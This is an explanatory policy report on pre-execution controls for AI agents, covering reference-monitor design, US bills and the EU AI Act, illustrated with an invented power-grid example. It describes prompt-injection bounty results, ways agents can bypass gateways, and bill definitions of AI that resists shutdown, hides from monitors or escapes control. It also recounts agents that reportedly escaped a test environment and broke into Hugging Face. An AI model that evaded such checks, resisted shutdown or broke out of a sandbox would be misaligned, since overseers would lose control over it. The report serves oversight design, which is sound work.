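# Mandatory pre-execution controls on high-risk AI actions: design, scope and national security arguments

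## What it means to block an AI action before it executes

A pre-execution control is a mechanism outside an AI model that allows or blocks an action before it can take effect. These controls apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software, accounts or equipment. An action is a step by an agent that changes something outside the model, such as a payment, a deletion or a command to a machine. Researchers and security companies already build such controls. Some people want governments to require them for high-risk actions, which are those a rule singles out because their possible harm is severe, widespread or hard to undo.

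### From a request to an effect

An agent is a language model with other software around it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, lists the parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model produces text, and nothing in the world changes until another program reads that text and acts on it.

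*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI action's path to execution into stages. In an invented example, an electricity company uses an agent to prepare maintenance, and a planner types "get Line 7 ready for tomorrow's repair".

1. The agent turns the request into a goal: Line 7 must carry no current by 06:00.
2. It makes a plan, which is to look up the repair schedule, check the load on the neighbouring Line 8, and open the circuit breaker that feeds Line 7. (A circuit breaker is a switch that can cut the current on a power line.)
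3. It writes a tool call, the structured request by which an agent asks other software to carry out an action. This one reads, in effect, "breaker 12, open, 06:00".
4. A gateway program, which holds the login to the company's control system, sends the command. The breaker opens.

The planner did not mention breaker 12 or 06:00. The agent supplied both, and it could have supplied breaker 21 instead. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, stress that the final operation can differ materially from the request. They add that conditions can change before the operation runs, so that an approval covers an earlier version of the action or a piece of evidence has expired. The check therefore needs to examine the finished command rather than the request or the plan.

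The example gives AI slightly more control than official advice recommends. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers the computers that run physical equipment. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there and tells owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A company that followed this advice would have a person confirm the command to breaker 12.

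A block can prevent the effect at any point before the gateway sends the command, but no upstream control can prevent it afterward. Wu and colleagues use "execution boundary" for the last place where a system can deny the action. The more general term, "enforcement point", means the place where a control actually stops an action or lets it through. In the example, the gateway is the natural enforcement point because it has the login and the agent does not.

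*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the check as a cycle. The monitor suspends the tool call *t* and computes the state it would produce from the current state *s*, written s′ = Δ(s, t). It applies a policy Π (the written, machine-readable rules), which returns either Allow or Block for s′. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. If the result is Block, the monitor discards s′ and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

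Suppose Lines 7 and 8 each carry 60% of Line 8's capacity, and opening breaker 12 would shift all of Line 7's load onto Line 8. The predicted state s′ then has Line 8 at 120%, so a policy that forbids any line above 100% returns Block, and the breaker stays closed. The verdict's reliability depends on the accuracy of Δ. If the monitor's model of the grid is a month out of date, it will predict the wrong state and apply a sound rule to it.

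### Five safeguards and the moments at which they act

People who argue about AI safety rules often treat quite different measures as rivals. Breaker 12 shows how little they overlap.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it can stop | In the breaker example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review: government or independent testing of a model | Before the developer makes the model available | The release of a model with dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Testers find that the model obeys instructions planted in repair files, and the developer holds it back |
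| Training the model to refuse | While the model composes its output | The proposal | The model declines to write the command |
| Pre-execution control | Between the tool call and the effect | One particular action | The gateway refuses the command and the breaker stays closed |
| Kill switch: the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a running AI system | Once someone has noticed trouble | Further actions | Breaker 12 is open, but staff halt the agent before it reaches breaker 13 |
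| Audit after the fact | After the effect | Repetition | Engineers trace the command and correct the rules |

Pre-release review, which the White House has set up on a voluntary basis, examines a model but not what a company later connects it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, grants those privileges. The same model may draft letters for one operator and open circuit breakers for another, and pre-release testers have no way to examine the access each operator will give it.

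Training a model to refuse makes it propose bad actions less often, but it can still propose them. Attackers usually get past this training through prompt injection, in which they put instructions into an email or a document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into forbidden actions. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy that relied on the model alone to resist, while a comparable group succeeded in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive policy that software checked before each tool call.

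The gap is large and fits the theory. However, Uchibeke was testing his own design, and the groups were comparable but not randomly assigned. A gate that refused every request would also score zero, so the score means little without a count of the harmless actions refused. The checks took a median of 53 milliseconds, which would not matter for a repair scheduled for tomorrow but might for equipment that has to react at once.

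A pre-execution control blocks a single action, while a kill switch shuts down the whole system. A kill switch can therefore end behaviour that no rule foresaw, but only after somebody notices it. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, on a bill that would make developers of powerful AI keep such a switch, quotes a sympathetic security executive, TJ Marlin, who calls detection "the real bottleneck". He also says that if an agent has already attacked a network, shutting it down does nothing about the flaws it found there or the presence it established.

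Audit comes last and depends on records that an incident may already have made unreliable. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on and approves payments through the agent. The payments carry the agent's trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, and the attack is discovered late. The same guidance advises operators to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This pre-execution control helps keep audit possible and shows how the measures complement each other, since each covers a moment that the others miss.

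### The reference monitor

Computer security had a theory of the pre-execution check long before language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Guarding the building did not stop a logged-in user from writing a program to take control of the machine. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is a grid with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The only entry in the maintenance agent's row might be "read status" under breaker 12.

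The approach assumes that whoever makes the request may be malicious and relies entirely on the checker. This suits agents because nobody can vouch for everything a model will output. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent policies, likewise says the monitor should block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism, all of which are harder to meet than they appear.

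The enforcement point must always be invoked. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made this a general design principle, called complete mediation. For an agent, it means that every path to a protected effect must pass through the enforcement point. The paths to Breaker 12 may include the gateway, a script that the agent writes and runs, and an engineer's remote login whose password is in a file the agent can read. Checking only the gateway leaves the other two open. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) finds that checks on tool calls may not observe every execution path. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, before they are executed, so that it can check a harmful step even inside a tool that looks harmless.

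"Always" also means throughout the agent's run. If an operator checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can later use what the Australian Signals Directorate calls a stale "allow" decision.

The mechanism must also be tamper-proof. *Agenra* bars the agent from changing the policy, altering the values the monitor relies on or issuing approvals. At the electricity company, the agent's account would not have permission to edit the gateway's rules, whatever reasons the agent gave.

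Anderson's third requirement is that the control must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *Agenra* checks calls by default with a compact core written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs about the code. *AgentBouncer* applies fixed rules first and passes whatever they do not cover to a second language model, which judges whether the request is necessary and safe. This lets it handle cases that nobody anticipated, but nobody can test a language model exhaustively, so this part of the design falls short of the requirement whatever its success rate.

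Anderson described a Honeywell computer of the period whose memory check did not always apply. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write anything outside that area, the program called the supervisor, a part of the operating system, and the hardware suspended its check while most of the supervisor ran. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. A gateway has the same flaw if it approves a tool call and then lets the tool do anything it likes with full credentials.

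Anderson also had a low opinion of testing by attack, because it can prove that a system has a flaw but not that the system is secure. The same limit applies to Uchibeke's zero in 879. Those attackers found no way through, but a fixed rule with a gap would fail every time once somebody found the gap.

Complete mediation is the awkward property to write into a rule because it belongs to an installation, not a product. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their specification does not establish it. A company could buy a control with flawless decision logic and still have an agent that reaches breaker 12 by another route. The theory also does not cover everything outside the computer. Anderson assumed that other measures had confirmed each user's identity and protected the site and the communication lines.

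### Why supporters want prevention

The argument for blocking an action in advance is that some harms cannot be undone and agents act too fast for anyone to step in. Das (2026) argues in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* that an agent can reroute power or water within a single run of the model, before any operator or regulator can intervene. A log written afterwards can provide evidence that a rule existed, but it cannot reduce the harm already done. Das therefore wants to block any action whose authority nobody can verify, and one of his examples is a command to open an industrial valve. He limits the proposal to critical systems and thinks it disproportionate for ordinary AI uses. He is an independent inventor, and his text is an individual draft that does not represent the position of the internet standards body to which he submitted it.

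A reversible command can have irreversible consequences. Staff can close breaker 12 again in a moment, but if a patient at home depended on a machine that the line supplied, they cannot undo the harm. A rule based only on whether a *command* is reversible would miss this case.

Blocking an action also has consequences. Suppose Line 7 is overheating and the agent correctly tries to disconnect it. If the gateway blocks the command, or has failed and blocks everything, the line stays live. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest where doing nothing is safe, as with most payments and deletions, and weaker for equipment that sometimes has to respond quickly.

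### What a block cannot judge

A pre-execution control compares an action with rules and with information. It has no independent view of either.

Rules can be wrong or missing. If the company never wrote a rule about Line 8's capacity, the gateway will open breaker 12 and overload Line 8, even though it is working as designed. *Agenra* acknowledges that a separate test of the task may reveal a requirement missing from the policy, but that the monitor cannot enforce a rule nobody installed. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

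An action can pass every check and still be wrong if the information being checked is false. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. At the electricity company, somebody might have swapped two labels in the equipment register, so that "breaker 12" is really the switch for a hospital. Wu and colleagues list questions their design leaves open, including whether the recorded intention matches what the person wanted, whether the evidence is true, and whether the device then carries out the command correctly.

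A government could use a mandate to compel companies to enforce their rules on every action, but it would still need another way to make the rules good and the registers accurate.

### Three questions that debate runs together

One question is whether such a control stops harmful actions in real installations, where there are ways around it, without refusing or delaying too many harmless ones. Engineers can measure much of this.

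Whether the control should be compulsory is a separate question. An electricity company has its own reasons to avoid blacking out a town and may install a good gateway without being required to. Supporters of a mandate have to show that companies would do too little voluntarily, perhaps because much of the harm falls on other people, and that a legal duty would produce working controls and not just paperwork.

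Whether requiring the gateway is a matter of national security is a separate question. Governments require many kinds of safety equipment without involving defence or intelligence agencies. Someone could think the gateway is effective and should be required by law, but still want an ordinary energy regulator to write and enforce that law. Advocates of the national security label need a further argument about the threat, or about powers that ordinary regulators lack.

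## What governments require or have proposed

Members of the US Congress introduced several bills on AI agents and military AI in 2026, and the European Union has had a broad AI law, the AI Act, since 2024. None of these would require companies generally to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Most would require a related measure, such as an off switch for use after an accident, a register of agents, or human judgment over a weapon. One paragraph of the AI Act comes closest in civilian law, but it covers only systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features.

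The last column of the table applies a single test: must somebody or something be able to stop an action before it happens?

| Instrument | Status, early December 2026 | Who must comply | Trigger | Blocks actions in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Introduced in the House | Large sellers of costly AI systems | A serious incident | No. It stops a system afterwards |
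| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced in the House, under revision | Developers of the most advanced models | Imminent catastrophic risk | Only by suspending a whole model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others | Use of an agent | Perhaps. The standards would cover denying actions |
| AI AGENT Act, S. 5051 | In a Senate committee | Consumer agents and very large platforms | An agent seeks access | No. It keeps out unregistered agents |
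| Gillibrand's military AI bill | Introduced in the Senate | Department of Defense | "High-consequence decisions" | Yes, through bans and human decisions |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Introduced in the Senate | Department of Defense | Lethal force, nuclear weapons, domestic spying | Partly. It leaves the amount of human judgment open |
| Senate defence bill, S. 4784 | Through committee; final text under negotiation | Department of Defense | Lethal force, nuclear launch | For nuclear launch. Otherwise people must be able to intervene |
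| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Law; applies from December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems | High-risk use | No. People must be able to override or stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Law; applies from December 2027 | Makers and users of remote biometric identification | A claimed match | Yes, but without a compulsory technical lock |
| Das's internet draft | No official standing | Nobody | Any action that a policy selects | Yes, by design |

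### Shutting a system down after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) names the sponsors as Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The House recorded the bill's introduction as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026.

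The bill covers a company only if its AI system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current US market prices for cloud computing. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year, and the company must offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

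These tests identify large AI sellers, regardless of which systems an agent can access. The electricity company with breaker 12 would not be covered by the bill, because it uses an agent on its own lines but does not sell one. Its supplier might be covered, but it cannot see the breaker. If the company built its agent on a cheap model instead, the agent could open the same breaker and neither firm would have a duty under the bill.

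Whether a model meets the computing test also depends on prices. Suppose a model took $120 million of computing to develop. If cloud prices then fall by 20%, the same computing costs $96 million and the model drops below the threshold, although its capabilities have not changed. The Secretary can correct this in the yearly update.

A company covered by the bill would need the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Suspending an account is the closest to prevention, because it applies to accounts that pose only a *risk* of a serious incident. The Secretary must also consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, switching off one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup. All of these measures act on a model, an ability or an account.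 If the supplier suspended the electricity company's account, for example, the agent could neither open breaker 12 nor look up the repair schedule.

The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four events:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
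- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

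Only one of these requires anyone to suffer harm. A system that quietly resisted being switched off would count immediately. A blackout that an agent caused because of a mislabelled breaker would probably have to cause ten deaths or $100 million in damage to count, since the agent was pursuing the goal its operator gave it.

H.R. 9917 does not impose a pre-execution control, because the Secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so the government could find out two weeks after the company does. After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance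 by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that barely meets the $500 million test, $20 million is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology. For one that earns $20 billion a year, it is a little over a third of a day's revenue. The penalty is therefore smallest relative to revenue for the developers whose systems are most widely used, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

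A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service down for a week before the Secretary had to respond. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A mistake by a gate on single actions would disrupt less. If the gate wrongly refused the command to breaker 12, a hospital using the same model to draft letters would be unaffected.

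The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before anyone has died. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on an advanced model, or its use of one, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official would still have to recognise the danger in time, gather evidence and sign the order. That process may work for a model that can design weapons, but it is too slow for a command that exists for half a second. Because the power applies to models, stopping individual actions would require a different rule.

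### Why a failed test does not count

H.R. 9917 excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

The exclusion probably exists because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. For instance, they may tell a model that they are about to shut it down to see whether it interferes. Without the exclusion, the company would have to file a report every time the model interfered, and the Secretary could order the company to shut down a system that had never been used outside the laboratory. Companies would then have a reason to test less, or to use less provocative tests.

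The bill does not make clear whether its exclusion for testing still applies once AI agents escape the test environment. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, recounts how OpenAI's agents left a supposedly isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government lawyer could argue that this was a covered incident because red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Lieu's published text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so he may not have had such a case in mind.

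A drafter could settle the point by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. Even then, the government would gain the power to act only after the break-in. Preventing the break-in would have taken a working barrier between the test environment and everyone else's computers, which H.R. 9917 does not require.

### Standards for agents and a register of them

The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses an earlier problem, that many organisations do not know what agents are running on their networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on September 9, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for inventorying agents, verifying who built and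 runs each one, monitoring them as they work, and being able to "allow, deny, or revoke" their access and actions. Axios also lists tamper-proof logs and reports that NIST would have a year from enactment to write the standards.

"Deny" is the most promising word in any of the civilian bills. A standard on denying actions could describe exactly the gateway in front of breaker 12. It could also describe a screen where staff cancel an agent's login after a complaint, because the office's summary uses the phrase "at any time", which includes after the action has run. NIST would have to decide between these readings. The summary doesn't list actions that must wait for a check or give a threshold of harm from which NIST could derive such a list.

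The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Accounts differ a little on federal contractors. Axios writes that the bill would "push for" contractors to meet the standards when they bid for new deals, while Gottheimer's office says the bill would require contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. On either account, a federal agency that runs hydroelectric dams would have to take the standards seriously, but a private electricity company would not unless it wanted federal business. Purchasing rules do sometimes spread to other customers, because a supplier may prefer to sell one product to everybody, but suppliers would have no obligation to do so.

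Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks is a security company, and GoDaddy and Infoblox do business in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox praised the bill in its statement for promoting standards built on that system. The standards may still be good, but NIST would have reason to check whether a requirement improves control or mainly expands the market for a vendor's products.

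Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mostly about competition. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million US customers the right to appoint an agent to shop, post and change settings for them. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate commerce committee.

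The draft does require a company that offers an agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, before the agent may use a platform's interface. The FTC may let companies self-certify their registrations, and then has up to 180 days to evaluate them, so an agent could apparently spend people's money for months before any official had reviewed it. Registration also does not check individual purchases. A registered agent that misreads "book a good hotel in New York", the law firm's example, can still book a ruinously expensive one.

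The draft forbids an agent to act against its user's directions or in ways that cause reasonably foreseeable harm, and it requires records of everything the agent does. Violations could be expensive because the FTC would count each affected user separately, but this enforcement comes only after the agent has acted. The draft also makes it somewhat harder for platforms to block agents. A platform that turns an agent away on security grounds must report its reasons and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem. The draft suggests 14 days, during which the platform may keep the agent out. The FTC can overrule the platform's decision.

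One provision could become an advance check. It would require NIST to find or write standards for "scope-limited and revocable delegation credentials", which are digital permissions that cover some tasks and not others. If a user's permission covered purchases up to $200, a platform could refuse a $900 hotel booking without understanding anything about the agent. However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user. Such an agent would bypass the access route meant for agents and every limit attached to it. This gap would fail Anderson's first requirement, because a check on one path does little if another path stays open.

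### Human judgment in military AI

Military bills come closer to requiring a human decision before a machine acts, but they would apply only to the Department of Defense. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. According to Responsible Statecraft, it would bar the military from killing with autonomous weapons unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also prohibit using AI to deploy nuclear weapons or to spy on people in the United States without a legal reason.

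NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* described the proposed limits as a ban on killing without human authorization. The quoted wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. A commander might choose a search area in the morning and let the weapon pick its targets in the afternoon. A lawyer could call that level of judgment appropriate, even though nobody authorized the particular strike. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that a Pentagon directive already uses the phrase and that it has lacked a clear definition.

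Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on June 2, is stricter. Its principle, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), is that AI may support but not replace human judgment in "high-consequence decisions". These include nuclear targeting, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations with effects outside the military's own systems. The cyber operations are most like the work of a civilian AI agent, because the action may be only a command sent to someone else's computer. The bill would also ban outright the use of AI to target or launch nuclear weapons and the development of fully autonomous offensive weapons, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026).

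It is less clear how absolute the bans are. PolicyRisk summarises a bill numbered S. 4656, which appears to be Gillibrand's, as letting the Secretary of Defense ask Congress to approve particular autonomous systems that the bill would otherwise forbid. The request would need a classified case for military necessity and a plan for human judgment, and Congress would have to handle it on a fast timetable. The approval would cover a type of weapon and might come years before any single use of it.

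Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined Gillibrand's bill and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress takes up every year. Lawmakers often use that bill to advance proposals that would not get a vote of their own.

Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her text to go into the defence bill too. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee instead mostly followed a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, when it finished its version on June 10. The committee repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment and tries to make it specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its operation and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The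 operators' powers are for interrupting a weapon, so they are closer to a kill switch than to a pre-execution gate.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the text flatly prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so AI could still play a large part in planning the strike that a human approves.

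None of this is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The text that the House Armed Services Committee approved would require the Pentagon to update its directive but let the Pentagon decide far more of the detail. President Trump ordered a rewrite of that directive on June 5, so the administration could change the meaning of "appropriate" regardless of what Congress does.

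By mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The disputes were about the size of the defence budget and military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine as expecting the policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". The AI provisions could therefore stall over issues unrelated to AI.

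### The two-person check in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly through a list of uses. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it automatically, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

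These requirements let people step in but don't make the system wait for them, so a system that acts unless somebody presses stop can apparently comply. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, so an agent in charge of breaker 12 might count. If it did, the company would need trained staff who could override it, but Article 14 would not require anybody to approve the command first.

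Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying a person at a distance by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor with a photograph of a banned fan, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

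This qualifies as an advance check because it applies to a single decision and blocks it until someone approves. A drafter could adapt the structure for agents by replacing the match with a tool call, so that nobody may release a payment or open a breaker until two qualified people have confirmed that action.

The two-person rule would need several changes before it could apply to AI agents. In the stadium example, the AI system only makes an identification and people act on it, so they have time to check it first. An agent with its own login has no such pause unless an engineer builds one. Article 14 also lets providers either build an oversight measure into the system or leave it to the organisation using the system, so it does not require a technical lock. The Act's recital on the two-person rule suggests that automatically recording the two confirmations in the system's logs could be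 enough. A guard who turned the visitor away after one confirmation would break the rule, but the software would not have to stop him.

The rule also depends on the two people checking separately, because a second reviewer who trusts the first adds little more than a signature. The Act drops the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exempts many of the cases where a false match would do the most damage.

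No one is legally bound by the check yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which include biometric identification and electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

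The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are a matter for the member states. If an army shares a system with a civilian agency, the Act covers the civilian use. Under this law, the national security label therefore reduces controls, because an operator who can show that a system serves only national security does not have to comply with Article 14.

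### A technical draft without legal force

The most direct proposal for blocking actions is a design by Das, not a proposal from a parliament or regulator. He posted it on September 5, 2026 as an internet draft, which is how people submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes technical standards for the internet. According to the notice at the top of the draft, such documents are valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". This one expires on March 9, 2027. Companies do not have to follow it, and legislators cannot treat it as an agreed standard.

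Das leaves it to lawyers and regulators to decide what a rule requires. His system takes their answer in machine-readable form and holds the proposed action in a "Non-Effective State" until the conditions are met. In the stadium example, the software that locks the turnstile would ignore the match until it had two separate, valid confirmations, and the guard could not bypass this step. The software would still act on the match if both confirmations were careless. Das notes that using his design does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

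He also argues that the same gap exists outside the EU. South Korea, Japan, China, Texas and Colorado all have AI rules, but he says these, like the EU's, rely on written duties that do not make a forbidden act technically impossible. He lists China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Judging by their subjects, these rules govern what AI systems show to people, so they may cover an agent that publishes a video but do not obviously cover one that sends a command to a circuit breaker.

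This is thin evidence that such requirements are absent worldwide, because it rests on one inventor's reading of other countries' laws, and he is promoting a design that would fill the gap he describes. His claim does fit the EU text and the American bills, whose details can be checked. It may not hold for rules in particular industries, since a regulator of payments or railways may have required automatic blocking long before anyone built an AI agent.

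### The new Congress

Any of the American bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump remains president and can veto bills that Congress passes. Axios reported in September that his officials had pressed other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, and that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session.

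Crowell & Moring reports that Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) again. His Republican partner on the bill, Moran, now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and intends to help write AI bills. That gives the act a better chance of passing than most bills.

The FRONTIER Act is also advancing, but it may be losing its Republican support. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to require more reporting of safety incidents and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. With only one party behind it, the bill could pass the new House easily and still be vetoed by the president.

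Other proposals would work through the courts. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and another by Trahan, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Companies that expect to pay damages would have a reason to install pre-execution controls, and they could choose designs that suit their own systems. But this only works if the company can pay and the victim can prove where the attack came from. It also does not address harms that money cannot repair, which were the main reason supporters of mandatory controls wanted prevention.

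Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who disable technical safeguards, according to news reports that the firm cites. These penalties would help protect a pre-execution gate from its owner's staff, a weakness that software can't fully remove, but someone would first have to require the gate.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is probably the easiest place to require pre-execution checks. Its standards would already cover denying an agent's actions, and it already applies to federal agencies and their contractors. A short amendment could direct NIST to list the actions that an agency must hold until a check has passed, though deciding what to list would be the hard part. The rule would then be tried first inside the government.

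## Deciding which actions must be checked

A law that requires pre-execution controls must define which actions need them. Drafters can set the scope by the size of the AI model, by the sector that uses it, or by the possible consequences of the action. Each choice covers a different set of companies and misses different accidents.

### Models, sectors or actions

Lawmakers usually measure a model's size by how much computing its developer used to train it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable. Training compute is fairly easy to measure because a developer can calculate it before release. However, *Hardware-Level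 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on the figures developers report.

Model size is a poor measure of the risk of any particular action. Suppose the electricity company runs a small free model on an office computer and gives it the login to the gateway. The model mixes up two digits and opens breaker 21 instead of breaker 12, cutting power to the wrong street. A rule based on model size would not require a check on that action, but it would cover one of the largest models on the market when an employee asks it to correct the commas in a draft letter. Both cases are invented, but any model with the login could open the wrong breaker by mistake.

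A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the leading models three years from now would take 64 times as much compute to train as today's, and many ordinary models would exceed the threshold. At the same time, *Beyond Training* lists ways to build a very capable model below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or giving it more computing time when it answers.

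*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a different limit on the system itself, a legal ceiling on how much agency developers may build into it. This might restrict a highly autonomous system of any size. The small maintenance model would probably still be allowed because it follows a narrow routine, even though it controls a breaker.

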